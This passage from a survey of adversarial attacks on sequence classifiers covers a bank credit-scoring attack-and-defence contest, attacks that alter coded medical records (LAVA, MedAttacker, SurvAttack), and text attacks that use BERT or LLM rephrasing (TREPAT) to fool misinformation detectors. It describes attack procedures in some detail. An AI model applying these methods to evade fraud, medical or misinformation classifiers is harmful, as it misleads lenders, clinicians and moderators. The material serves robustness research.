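$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{1/\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{genuine}} + 1/\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{altered}}}$$

A model with 0.75 on genuine data and 0.25 on altered data scores 0.375, below the ordinary average of 0.5, so a defender can't score well by ignoring attacks. But the score also rewards accuracy on genuine data. A model that falls from 0.75 to 0.70 under attack scores 0.72, and one that falls from 0.70 to 0.65 scores 0.67, although the attack lowered both by 0.05.

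### Attacks on a model the attackers had

In the first phase, 58 participants submitted 649 attacks on the organisers' GRU. As a starting point, the organisers supplied a simple attack that took the two clients whom the model placed most confidently in each class and copied their last ten transactions into the histories of clients from the opposite class. Under this attack, the model's ROC AUC was about 0.69, hardly lower than without an attack.

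The best participants brought it down to about 0.25, making most of that progress in about two weeks. (The first version of the paper gave the starting value as 0.6 and the final value as 0.2.) Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that a bank has about two weeks to act if its model leaks. This estimate is rough at best, because the participants were experienced teams competing for prizes and had a file of client histories ready to edit.

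A ROC AUC of 0.25 is worse than chance: the model ranks a random defaulter as safer than a random reliable payer three times out of four. The participants did not have the labels of the clients they were altering, so they had to guess who would default. Reversing the GRU's own ranking would have given them an AUC of 0.31, so the teams that reached 0.25 probably used a more accurate classifier of their own to decide whose score to raise and whose to lower.

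In the defence task, 42 participants, some of whom also competed as attackers, tried to build a more robust model. At this stage their models only had to withstand an attack the organisers had prepared in advance. The best score was 0.72, and it did not improve in the last month.

### Attacks on hidden models

The organisers held two tournaments, one midway through the contest and one at the end. For each, they took two solutions from each of the ten best teams in each task, then ran all 20 attacks against all 20 defended models. The attackers received new client files and had 24 hours to alter them. They knew the original GRU but not the models that the defenders had built to replace it, and they could not send queries. After the first tournament, the organisers stopped counting pairs in which a team attacked its own defence.

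Alexander Dudin, later a co-author of the paper, won the attack task with a variation of SamplingFool. For each client, the attack repeats these steps ten times, once for each permitted change:

1. It generates 10,000 candidate histories.
2. It ranks them by the score from a substitute model.
3. It keeps the best 100 and builds the next candidates from them.

The substitute was either the organisers' GRU or an average of 100 tree-based models, chosen at random. Each tree-based model used a different subset of features and was much less accurate than the GRU, but according to Zaytsev and colleagues, this poor accuracy did not weaken the attack. Kurakin and colleagues explain that a varied group can help because a change that fools every model in the group is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. The search scores 100,000 histories per client, which an attacker can do on their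 own computer but not by querying a bank.

In the final tournament, the winning attack lowered ROC AUC by an average of 0.057 across the defenders' models, and the tenth-placed attack lowered it by 0.017. The average across the ten teams was 0.033, so the fall of about 0.05 that Zaytsev and colleagues give as an average describes the two strongest attacks better than the typical finalist. The best defence scored 0.70 and the tenth 0.61.

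The paper describes the effect of even the leading attacks as slight, which it was compared with the collapse in the first phase. But these classifiers are weak even before an attack. A model with a ROC AUC of 0.70 is only 0.20 better than chance, so a fall of 0.05 removes a quarter of that advantage, which a lender would notice.

### Every attack against every model

After the contest, Zaytsev and colleagues rebuilt the main solutions and tested them against each other on the contest data. The plain network is the original GRU. The averaged network runs the same GRU on several random samples of each history. The other four models use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

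The boosted trees take 400 summary features as input instead of the sequence itself. Most of these features are totals or averages for a single merchant code. Because labelled clients were scarce, the researchers trained the trees to reproduce the averaged network's predictions, and the trees were more accurate than the network.

Most of the attacks are greedy searches that choose each of the ten changes from 1,000 candidates. The exception in the table is a gradient attack, a variant of the token FGSM from the 2021 bank study. Each column heading names the substitute, and each figure is the ROC AUC of the row's model after the attack. "Winner's trees" are an ensemble like the one that won the attack task.

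| Model | No attack | Ten random changes | Plain network, greedy | Plain network, gradient | Boosted trees | Winner's trees | Network and boosted trees | Network and winner's trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Averaged network | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Boosted trees | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
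| Two tree models | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Five tree models | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Trees with a filter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

An attack does great damage to the model it was made for but very little to a model of another kind. The plain network falls from 0.70 to 0.33 under the gradient attack made for it, but only to 0.69 under the attack made for boosted trees. The boosted trees fall from 0.74 to 0.38 under the attack made for them, but only to 0.72 under the greedy attack made for the network. Ten random changes lower the boosted trees to 0.73, so choosing the changes to fool the network gained the attacker almost nothing against the trees.

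Zaytsev and colleagues say that boosted trees are more robust than networks, but the table supports this only if the attacker guesses the type of model wrong. Under greedy attacks made for them, the trees lost 0.36 and the network 0.31. Even attacks made with the winner's trees, which were not a copy of the target, brought the boosted trees down to 0.60. In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues also found that the ranking of model families under black-box attack can change with how the evaluator enforces the rules, so we can't assume that trees are safer in general. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that attacks made with gradients remained effective against other kinds of model in card-fraud data.

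Attacking two substitutes at once helped less than one might expect. The attack guided by the average score of the network and the boosted trees severely degraded the trees' performance but left the network at 0.67, and the attack guided by the network and the winner's trees did roughly the reverse. The figures for these two attacks look swapped in the row for the ensemble of two tree models, because that ensemble contains the boosted trees and fell to 0.43 when the attacker used those trees alone.

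The researchers repeated part of the test on a second dataset, in which the model predicts whether a client will leave the bank. Client histories average 100 transactions, and the attacker could change three or five. With five changes, the network's score fell from 0.77 to 0.34 under the attack made for it and to 0.71 under the attack made for trees. The trees' score fell from 0.82 to 0.34 under the attack made for them and to 0.76 under the attack made for the network. The main pattern therefore also appears outside the contest data, although two datasets are still not many.

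### Averaging over samples of the history

The organisers gave the averaged network as an example of a defence that takes little effort to add. It runs the GRU on nine random samples, each containing 90% of the client's transactions, and averages the nine predictions. In the first version of the paper, Zaytsev and colleagues describe using ten samples and also shuffling the transactions. The bank doesn't have to retrain the model, but it has to run it nine or ten times per client.

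Averaging works surprisingly well on the contest data. The greedy attack that lowered the plain network's score to 0.40 left the averaged network at 0.70. A gradient attack aimed at the averaged network lowered its score only from 0.71 to 0.70. A greedy attack aimed at it might have done better, but the table doesn't include one.

Shuffling and sampling probably weaken the attack by disturbing the order and combination of changes it depends on. The samples still contain most of the altered transactions. If ten of 300 transactions are false, a 90% sample contains nine of them on average, and about a third of the samples contain all ten. The averaged network was also slightly more accurate on genuine data, so the order of purchases evidently matters little for predicting default.

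The averaging defence did worse on the second dataset, where three changes designed to fool the plain network lowered the averaged network's score from 0.76 to 0.67, and five lowered it to 0.59. A bank that had tested averaging only on the contest data would have been far too confident in it.

### Features an attacker can't change and a filter for suspicious transactions

Another way to defend the model is to use only information that an attacker cannot alter. Boosted trees restricted in this way had a ROC AUC of 0.69 on one half of the data and 0.63 on the other, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for the ordinary trees. That is a large loss of performance for immunity that depends partly on the contest's rules. Attackers in the contest could not change the time of a transaction, but a cardholder can choose when to shop.

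The winning defence team compromised with an ensemble that gave three quarters of the weight to three models of this protected kind and one quarter to two ordinary ones. It was among the most accurate models on genuine data, but an attack on the boosted trees still brought it down to 0.53. Presumably the attack changed the ordinary models' scores so much that they disrupted the ranking even with only a quarter of the weight.

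The same team's other solution was the most robust model in the table. It adds a filter, a separate set of boosted trees that estimates, for each transaction individually, whether an attacker is likely to have changed it. The model then makes its prediction using only the transactions that the filter did not flag. Its ROC AUC was 0.75 without an attack and never fell below 0.71 under any of the attacks. On the second dataset, it dropped from 0.80 to 0.78 at worst.

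The detectors in the 2021 bank study classified whole transaction histories, so a false alarm could keep an honest client from getting a loan. If this filter wrongly flags a transaction, it removes only that one out of 300, and the client still gets a score.

However, the researchers trained the filter on examples of known attacks, and no attack in the table was designed to get past it. Kurakin and colleagues warn that detectors work until the attacker learns of them, because the attacker can then look for a change that fools both the detector and the classifier. Sokerin and colleagues later did this with time series. An attacker who knew about the filter could train a copy and discard every candidate transaction that the copy flagged. This step would be easy to add to a greedy search, but it would leave fewer changes to choose from, and it is not known whether enough harmful ones would remain.

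Research on a related defence gives some reason for doubt. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of loans between private individuals, found that retraining helped most when the test attack belonged to the same family as the training attack. Zeng and colleagues tried a simpler check than a trained filter, pulling extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the mean, and found it unreliable as a defence.

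### Why a few purchases were enough in 2021

Two years before the contest, Fursov and colleagues concluded that adding a couple of purchases can fool a bank's model even if the attacker has never seen it. On their credit-scoring data, adding six purchases changed 56% of the predictions. In the tournament, however, altering ten transactions had little effect on most models.

Much of the difference comes from how closely the attacker's model resembled the target. In the main 2021 experiments, both were GRUs, trained for the same task on clients of the same bank and about equally accurate. The tournament's attackers also had a GRU and data from the right bank, but most of the defenders had switched to tree-based models that used summary features. When Zaytsev and colleagues varied the attacker's model, ten changes lowered ROC AUC by as much as 0.4 if that model was similar to the target, but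 by little more than random changes did if it had a different architecture. Allowing more changes made the attack much stronger when the models were similar, but hardly helped when their architectures differed.

The 2021 study included a smaller test of the same kind, with a convolutional network as the substitute for an LSTM. On the credit-scoring data, the share of answers changed by six added purchases dropped to 36%. On one of the two age datasets, four added purchases changed 20% of the answers instead of 81%. But on the other, the share rose from 53% to 70%, so using a different architecture does not reliably protect a model when both models are neural networks.

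Fursov and colleagues suspect that adding purchases at the end worked against the LSTM because recurrent networks give more weight to recent events. Trees that add up spending by merchant code would not share this weakness, because a purchase adds the same amount to the total wherever it appears in the sequence.

The two studies also measured different things. Since ROC AUC depends only on the ranking of clients, an attack that raises all their default scores equally can change many answers and leave ROC AUC unchanged. The 2021 study doesn't report ROC AUC, and the tournament results don't include the number of changed answers, so nobody can convert one set of figures into the other. The difference in measures probably isn't the whole explanation, because both studies found severe damage, each by its own measure, when the attacker had the target model.

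Finally, the models attacked in the 2021 study were undefended in the main tests, while the tournament's defenders had spent weeks preparing for an attack. The studies don't contradict each other, because a few changes can be enough against an ordinary network when the attacker has a similar one, but are much less effective against a different kind of model built to resist them.

Zaytsev and colleagues are less consistent in their paper on the contest. In the results section, they write that attacks on hidden models "only slightly impact the performance" and that a truly effective attack needs access to the model. In the conclusion, they stress that financial models are vulnerable "even in a blackbox context", with only 3% of transactions changed. In the paper's first version, they called the transfer of attacks moderate. The tournament scores fit the results section better, although "moderate"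 is perhaps the fairest word for the best attacks.

Both versions recommend keeping the model secret as the strongest defence. The tournament could not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the defenders had also rebuilt the models they hid. In the cross-table, an undefended network stayed at 0.69 when the attacker wrongly assumed it was made of trees, but undefended trees fell to 0.60 when the attacker correctly assumed trees but had different ones. Zeng and colleagues describe boosted trees as a common choice for fraud detection in practice, so an attacker guessing what type of model a bank uses would have a good chance of being right.

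## Experiments on medical records

CASCADA and DILMA both did worst on insurance records, and neither takes account of the structure of a medical history. Each visit can include codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The studies below treat the codes within a visit as unordered, so rearranging them has no effect, but moving a code to another visit changes the history. Medical records also contain far more different codes than the bank data. One study used insurance claims with roughly 8,000 to 9,000 different codes, compared with about 400 merchant codes in the credit-scoring data. Patients in that study had about 40 visits each, with four or five codes per visit.

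The codes also form a hierarchy. In ICD-9, the version before ICD-10, code 250 stands for diabetes and 250.0 for diabetes without complications. Under 250.0, 250.00 is type 2 diabetes and 250.01 is type 1. An attacker can use the hierarchy to find related diagnoses to substitute for the original.

### Changing hospital measurements

*Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep Predictive Models* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attack on patient records that changed measurements rather than codes. It used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Each record had hourly values for 19 vital signs and laboratory results over 48 hours, and an LSTM predicted whether the patient would die in hospital.

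The attacker has the model's parameters and looks for an altered record $X'$ that minimises

$$\max\{Z_a(X') - Z_b(X'),\, 0\} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |X'_{ij} - X_{ij}|$$

Here $Z_a$ is the model's score for its original answer, $Z_b$ is its score for the other answer, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changes. The first term reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The second adds up the sizes of the changes, which favours a few larger changes over many small ones. Suppose the attacker can change the answer by raising either one reading by 0.2 or ten readings by 0.03 each. The sums are 0.2 and 0.3, so the attacker changes one reading. A penalty on squared changes would favour changing ten readings (0.009 against 0.04).

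The attack changed more than half of the model's correct predictions of survival to predictions of death by altering about 3% of the readings (27 out of 912), none by more than 0.15 of its range. Changing predictions of death to predictions of survival was harder. The model already tended to produce false alarms, since only 41% of the patients it predicted would die did so.

If the sodium readings in the data ran from 125 to 155 mmol/L, a change of 0.15 would be 4.5 mmol/L, enough to make a normal reading abnormal. But Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to find the readings that hospital staff should check most carefully. The attack mostly changed recent readings, and sodium and creatinine were among the most sensitive measurements. *Susceptible temporal patterns discovery* (2021) used another attack on MIMIC-III to find patterns over time that doctors should monitor.

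### LAVA

In *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, An, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked models that make predictions from a patient's history of medical codes. Their white-box attack, LAVA, uses a saliency map and the target model's attention weights to choose which feature to change at a particular visit. The saliency map estimates how much each feature affects the prediction, and the attention weights indicate which parts of the history the model relies on most. LAVA is designed to make few changes and avoid detection.

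The attack lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. Ranking patients at random gives an area about equal to the proportion who have the outcome, so 0.08 would be no better than chance if 8% of patients had it.

Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, ran LAVA against RETAIN, a recurrent network that uses attention to pick out important visits and then important diagnoses within them. RETAIN's accuracy fell from 81% to 43% for predicting death in MIMIC-III, and from 73% to 44% for predicting high blood pressure in another dataset. They considered these falls similar to the original result, which they describe as a fall in accuracy from 50% to 8%. But the original figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, so they can't be compared with these accuracies.

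The 81% accuracy is not especially high. In the sample that Sun and colleagues took from the same database, 89% of the patients survived, so a model that always predicted survival would have done better there. But 43% is still poor, since guessing at random between two answers would average 50%.

Watson and Al Moubayed also trained a small network to distinguish altered records from genuine ones using SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It was right 77% of the time on MIMIC-III and 81% on the other dataset. LAVA's changes are evidently detectable to some extent, but this detector would raise far more false alarms than the ones that caught added purchases in the bank study.

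### MedAttacker

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that doesn't require access to the target model's parameters. The attacker sends altered records to the model and receives a risk score for each. The attacker learns by trial and error which positions are worth changing, and chooses each replacement by testing up to ten codes from the same disease category.

Here is one step on an invented patient whose heart-failure risk the model puts at 0.60. It predicts heart failure above 0.50.

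| Visit | Codes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 401.9 (high blood pressure), 305.1 (tobacco use) |
| 2 | 496 (chronic airway obstruction), 724.2 (low-back pain) |
| 3 | 786.50 (chest pain) |

1. The attacker measures how much each visit adds to the risk. The model gives 0.10 with no visits, 0.20 with the first, 0.50 with the first two and 0.60 with all three. The visits therefore add 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%.
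2. He removes each code in turn from the full record. Within visit 2, the risk is 0.45 without code 496 and 0.55 without code 724.2, which are falls of 0.15 and 0.05. Their probabilities are 75% and 25%.
3. He draws a visit and then a code. The chance of drawing code 496 in visit 2 is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%, and suppose that he does.
4. He tests codes from the same category. With 491.8 (other chronic bronchitis) the risk is 0.48, with 492.8 (emphysema) it is 0.57, and with 491.20 (obstructive chronic bronchitis) it is 0.63. He chooses 491.8.
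5. He records the fall of 0.12 as a reward, which makes him more likely to draw this position again.

The predicted risk is now below 0.50, so one replacement was enough. Otherwise, the attacker would have drawn another position, up to the limit on changes. Because he draws positions at random, he sometimes tries one that greedy search would skip, and he may find replacements that work only in combination.

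As printed, the formula for choosing a replacement selects the code that raises the risk most. This works when the model predicts that a patient will stay healthy, but an attacker who wants to hide a disease has to select the code that lowers the risk most, as in the example.

The researchers tested MedAttacker on insurance claims from patients with and without heart failure, kidney disease or dementia. The target models were RETAIN, SAnD (a transformer) and HiTANet (designed to use the timing of visits). The attacker could see 20 visits and change five codes. The table gives the percentage of test patients whose prediction changed from correct to wrong, first under PWWS (the synonym attack on text, here adapted to medical codes) and then under MedAttacker.

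| Disease | RETAIN | SAnD | HiTANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 8.8 / 9.0 | 2.8 / 3.5 | 20.0 / 23.1 |
| Kidney disease | 9.1 / 8.8 | 14.2 / 12.9 | 19.7 / 21.9 |
| Dementia | 14.3 / 14.7 | 5.4 / 4.4 | 25.1 / 26.8 |

These models withstood five changes much better than the undefended bank models withstood a few purchases. The percentages slightly understate the attack's success, because the denominator includes patients whom the model misclassified before the attack. If HiTANet classified 80% of the heart-failure patients correctly, MedAttacker changed 29% of those correct answers. The 23.1% in the table rises to 30.5% with 15 changes instead of five, and to 31.3% with five changes and access to 40 visits.

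MedAttacker was the best of the black-box attacks in six of the nine tests, but its lead over PWWS was small. On kidney disease, it fooled each model on an average of 245 of 1,686 patients, compared with 242 for PWWS. In a test on HiTANet, choosing replacements by their effect on the risk score mattered more than any other part of the method. Removing this step lowered the success rate by five percentage points, while removing the starting probabilities from steps 1 and 2 lowered it by less than one.

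LAVA, which had access to RETAIN's parameters, did better than MedAttacker on heart failure (12.3% against 9.0%) and kidney disease (10.9% against 8.8%), but worse on dementia (11.4% against 14.7%). Ye and colleagues suggest that the small dementia dataset made the gradients unreliable, but it is only 15% smaller than the kidney disease dataset, on which LAVA did better. An attacker with the parameters can also run black-box attacks such as MedAttacker, so the dementia result probably means that LAVA is not the strongest possible white-box attack.

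The paper recommends transformers as a defence because SAnD, a transformer, resisted the attack better than RETAIN on heart failure and dementia. But SAnD was easier to fool on kidney disease, so only two of the three results support the recommendation.

### SurvAttack

Survival models predict when a patient is likely to fall ill, not only whether. Their training data include many patients whose records end before the event happens, if it ever does. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) attacked four survival models that predict acute kidney injury from up to five visits. The records contain ICD-9 diagnoses and drug codes from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification, a separate hierarchy.

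The attacker can query the model and add, remove or replace codes. For each code, he collects its siblings, the other codes directly under the same parent. He keeps a sibling only if it appears in the records of more than 75% of the patients who have the original code. An encoder then turns the original and altered histories into vectors, and the cosine between the vectors measures how similar the histories are.

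He ranks possible edits by

$$h = \Delta F \cdot e^{\lambda s}$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in predicted time, $s$ is the similarity and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity matters. With $\lambda = 10$, an edit that shifts the time by 0.5 and leaves a similarity of 0.99 ranks above one that shifts it by 0.6 and leaves 0.95. The extra 0.04 of similarity multiplies the first score by 1.49. He makes the highest-ranked edits first and stops when the prediction has moved far enough or when he can't go further without bringing the similarity below 0.90.

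The researchers measured success by the c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. If one patient develops kidney injury after two years and another after five, the model should predict a shorter time for the first. The pair is still comparable if the second patient's record ends after five years without an injury, but not if it ends after one year. A random order gives a c-index of 0.5.

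| Survival model | All patients, no attack | Random edits | SurvAttack | Patients with kidney injury only, no attack | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.084 | 0.549 | 0.455 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.057 | 0.550 | 0.413 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.561 | 0.060 | 0.517 | 0.393 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.517 | 0.064 | 0.559 | 0.481 |

The paper's column headings for the last two models appear to be in the wrong order, because as printed they give different scores for the same unaltered patients. The table above corrects the order, and its figures now match the 56-point fall reported for N-MTLR in the paper's text.

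A c-index of 0.06 means that the model puts almost every pair of patients in the wrong order. To cause this, the attacker shortens the predicted times of patients with no recorded injury and lengthens those of patients who had one. In practice, the attacker would therefore need to know in advance who will develop kidney injury, which is what the hospital wants the model to predict. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that the attacker might learn this from a doctor's early judgement or an accurate earlier analysis.

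SurvAttack did much less damage among patients who all developed kidney injury, lowering the models' scores by between 0.08 and 0.14. The models were barely better than chance at ordering these patients even before the attack. The procedure as printed handles the patients from the shortest true time to the longest and gives each a longer predicted time than the last. That would put them in the right order, so the experiments presumably used the reverse.

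### What each study counts as a small change

A limit on the number of changed codes is simple to check. Five codes in 20 visits is about 6% of the codes that MedAttacker's attacker can see. But a count of changed codes, like WER, does not measure how much each change matters, so MedAttacker also requires each new code to be in the same category as the code it replaces.

Sun and colleagues combined the number of changes with their size. If $m$ is the largest change to any reading and $p$ is the share of readings changed, their distance is

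$$D = \sqrt{m^2 + 2p^2}$$

Changing 3% of the readings by at most 0.15 gives a $D$ of 0.16, while changing 30% of them by at most 0.05 gives 0.43. $D$ is therefore much larger for the second attack, even though the limit on each change is lower. Such a formula suits numerical measurements but not diagnosis codes, which have no magnitude.

To compare two diagnoses, MedAttacker and SurvAttack check only whether their codes belong to the same group. SurvAttack then compares the patient's state before and after the attack. An attacker could instead use a graded distance, counting the steps between the two diagnoses in the hierarchy. Going from type 2 diabetes to type 1 takes two steps, one up to their common parent and one down.

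A similarity test can allow a lot of editing. In an example from Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, the attack made 11 edits to a record with 44 codes, and the altered record's similarity to the original was still 0.96. The predicted time fell from 6.0 to 4.3, moving further from the true time of 6.9. It is hard to tell whether 0.96 is high without knowing how similar two different patients' records usually are on this scale. If many pairs of patients score above 0.90, an altered record can pass the test and still resemble someone else's.

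### Whether a changed code describes a changed patient

When an attack alters a diagnosis, it is especially hard to be sure that the correct label stays the same. Sun and colleagues warned in 2018 that adding high blood pressure and heart failure to the record of someone with neither would probably create a new disease, which was one reason they preferred to change few readings.

MedAttacker's example has the same problem. Three replacements lowered a patient's heart-failure risk from 0.70 to 0.33. The first changed alcohol abuse to alcohol dependence in remission, which suggests that the patient had stopped drinking. The second changed lower back pain to neck pain, and the third changed chronic airway obstruction to a form of chronic bronchitis. A doctor might reasonably lower the risk estimate after the first change, but perhaps not by half. The altered history is also odd because the patient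 is in remission at the second visit and abusing alcohol again at the third.

In the SurvAttack experiments, the attack added heart attack more often than any other diagnosis. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research in which a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6 times, and take this as a sign of what the models have learned. But given that risk, a model that predicts an earlier kidney injury after a heart attack is using the record correctly. The attack tried to shorten the predicted time to kidney injury for 2,984 of the 3,549 test patients, so it probably added many of the heart attacks to do this.

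One reply is that a false entry doesn't change the patient's true risk. If a clerk records a heart attack that never happened, the classifier's prediction could be wrong and lead to the wrong treatment. Counting such errors is a fair way to measure the damage that false records can do, but it is weaker evidence of a flaw in the classifier, because a doctor who trusted the same record would be misled too.

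The medical hierarchy only partly answers the objection. It rules out the replacements that most obviously describe a different patient, such as kidney failure for a skin complaint, but sibling codes can still contradict each other. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues point out that the two types of diabetes have different causes and almost never occur together, and that a hip fracture can't be both open and closed. MedAttacker has no rule against replacing one such code with the other.

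SurvAttack's requirement that the codes often occur together should exclude these pairs. The requirement makes sense for additions, because patients with the first code usually have the second. It is less convincing for replacements, since two drugs that doctors often prescribe together are not necessarily alternatives. It also applies only to the new code and the original code, not to the rest of the patient's history.

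The similarity score is the best of these safeguards because it covers the whole history. If a reliable encoder scores two records as nearly identical but the target's predictions for them are very different, the target is probably wrong. However, the encoder is also a network trained on survival data, so it may make the same mistakes as the target. Neither study reports asking clinicians to judge the altered records.

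A researcher could test the objection with ordinary patient data. For the MedAttacker example, they could find patients with similar histories, some with the original three codes and some with the replacements, and compare how many later had heart failure. If patients with the replacement codes had it about half as often, the fall in predicted risk would be justified. There might be too few matching patients to test three replacements at once, but testing common single replacements would be feasible.

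The clearest adversarial examples would use codes that differ only because of how someone filled in the record. Two doctors might code the same patient's lung disease differently, or a clinic might choose the code that pays better. Because the patient's health is the same under both codes, a large difference in predicted risk is hard to defend.

Limits on replacements may also explain why medical models look robust in one study and fragile in another. When Wang and colleagues let greedy search use any of 4,130 diagnoses, a single change always fooled their heart-disease model. MedAttacker was allowed five changes but could choose from at most ten related codes at each position, and it fooled its targets for 3% to 27% of patients. The models and search methods also differed, but an attacker who can add any diagnosis has an easier task.

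### Ordinary mistakes

Medical records and questions about them also contain accidental mistakes. Testing a model on these mistakes differs from attacking it, because an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage. In the MedAttacker study, random replacements changed between 0.4% and 1.9% of predictions, while chosen replacements changed up to 26.8%, so a hospital that tested only random coding errors would have thought its model almost perfectly stable.

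*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle missing or conflicting evidence in hospital records. The models answer questions by querying a database, so they are not classifiers of event sequences. The benchmark has 5,486 pairs of questions, and both questions in a pair use the same unaltered records. The Clean question can be answered from the records, while the Noise question changes one condition to something the records don't support.

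In one Noise question, the model must find the first insulin dose given after a patient's potassium exceeded 6.0 mmol/L. The record shows insulin at 09:00, the high potassium result at 10:00, and no insulin after that. The correct answer is that there was no such dose, supported by evidence from the record. Answering with the 09:00 dose ignores the order of events.

Across seven large models, average success was 62.2% on Clean questions and 37.9% on Noise questions. The gap varied greatly between models. Kimi-K2.5 fell from 82.4% to 37.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 74.6% to 53.5%. Training on these tasks raised the success of a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 12.1% to 70.4% on Clean questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on Noise questions. These figures don't measure how the models would perform if someone deliberately altered a record or worded a question to mislead them.

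### Models trained on millions of histories

The attacks on coded records described here target older, smaller models. MedAttacker's three datasets each contain about 9,500 to 12,300 patients, and the survival models were trained on about 70,000. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) describes a newer approach that trains a transformer on many coded histories, then adapts it to particular predictions. One such model, Med-BERT, was trained on 28 million patients.

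A pre-trained transformer might be harder to fool by replacing codes with related ones, because it has been trained on far more patients with each code and could learn that two codes for the same lung disease mean nearly the same thing. But pre-training could also give an attacker a better substitute model. If several hospitals adapted the same published transformer, the attacker could download it and search for adversarial changes on their own computer, without querying the hospitals' models.

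## Experiments with large language models that rewrite text

Someone attacking a medical model can look up related diagnoses in a published hierarchy. English has dictionaries of synonyms, but since 2020 many attacks on text have instead used a masked language model, which predicts replacement words that fit the sentence. In newer attacks, a large language model (LLM) trained to follow written instructions rewrites whole sentences or messages. The results usually read better than a text with a few words swapped. But an LLM rewriting freely can also remove whatever made the text spam or hate speech, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer.

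### Replacement words from a masked language model

BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, use BERT to fill gaps in the text they alter. BERT-Attack removes each word in turn to measure how much the target classifier's confidence depends on it. It then hides the most important word, tests BERT's predictions for the gap, and keeps the one that lowers the target's confidence most. It repeats this with the next most important word until the label changes.

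BERT learned from general English, so the replacement words it suggests can have the opposite meaning or belong to another subject. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give an example of each in *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (2023). BERT-Attack changed "top" to "bottom" in "rivals the top japanese animations", and BAE changed "performances" to "finances" in "the performances are immaculate".

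To prevent this, they trained BERT further on two tasks. For the task about meaning, they made two copies of each sentence, replacing about a fifth of the content words with synonyms or closely related words in one copy and with antonyms in the other. They then trained the model to place the original near the first copy and far from the second. For a single sentence, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(h,h^+)/\tau} + e^{f(h,h^-)/\tau}}$$

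where $h$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the embeddings of the original, the synonym copy and the antonym copy, $f$ is the cosine between two embeddings, and $\tau$ is 0.05. If both cosines are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If the antonym copy's cosine drops to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.13, so the model gains a lot from separating "top" from "bottom" even slightly.

The other task was ordinary gap-filling on text from the target's domain. To attack a classifier of short film reviews, for example, they trained BERT on a different collection of film reviews. They avoided the target's own training data because sentences that closely resembled it would be less likely to fool the target.

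The attack had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of dataset and target, with a limit of 75 queries per text (300 for long reviews). Against a BERT classifier of short film reviews, it succeeded on 65.4% of texts, compared with 55.4% for BERT-Attack and 56.4% for BAE. TextFooler, an older and simpler method that finds replacements by comparing word embeddings, reached 63.4%, so the extra training gained only two percentage points.

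Little of the gain came from learning the domain. Attacks using ordinary BERT succeeded on 56.4% of these reviews, and those using BERT with only the domain training succeeded on 56.7%. Adding the task about meaning raised this to 60.6%, and alternating between the two tasks instead of training on both at once raised it to 65.4%. The domain training made the sentences more natural by an automatic measure, but it also led the model to replace "performances" with "script" in the sentence above, which suits a film review but praises a different part of the film. DILMA's language model can also choose replacements that suit the domain but change the meaning.

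### TREPAT

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, a method that uses an LLM to rephrase text without having to accept every change. TREPAT splits a text into sentences or shorter fragments and obtains five rephrasings of each. It then compares each rephrasing with the original and breaks the difference into separate small changes.

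In one TREPAT example, an LLM rephrased a sentence about rising food prices. "Rise of" became "surge in", "is resulting in" became "has caused", and "discontent" became "unease". Applying one or more of these three changes gives seven altered sentences. Twenty changes would give more than a million, so TREPAT uses beam search. It tests altered texts on the target classifier, keeps the five that most reduce the probability of the original class, and adds further changes to those. If it runs out of changes, it rephrases the best text so far and continues.

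The attacks targeted a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions), BERT, and Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The classifiers were trained to detect propaganda, false claims, rumours on Twitter and extremely partisan news. The attacker could make 50 queries per text, because social media sites are thought to allow between 10 and 100 posts a day.

The table shows the share of texts on which each attack fooled BERT, then the average similarity between the altered texts that fooled it and the originals. The similarity measure is BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human ratings of how well two texts match. "Random order" is a version of BERT-Attack that doesn't rank words, and "whole rephrasings" is a version of TREPAT that doesn't break rephrasings into small changes.

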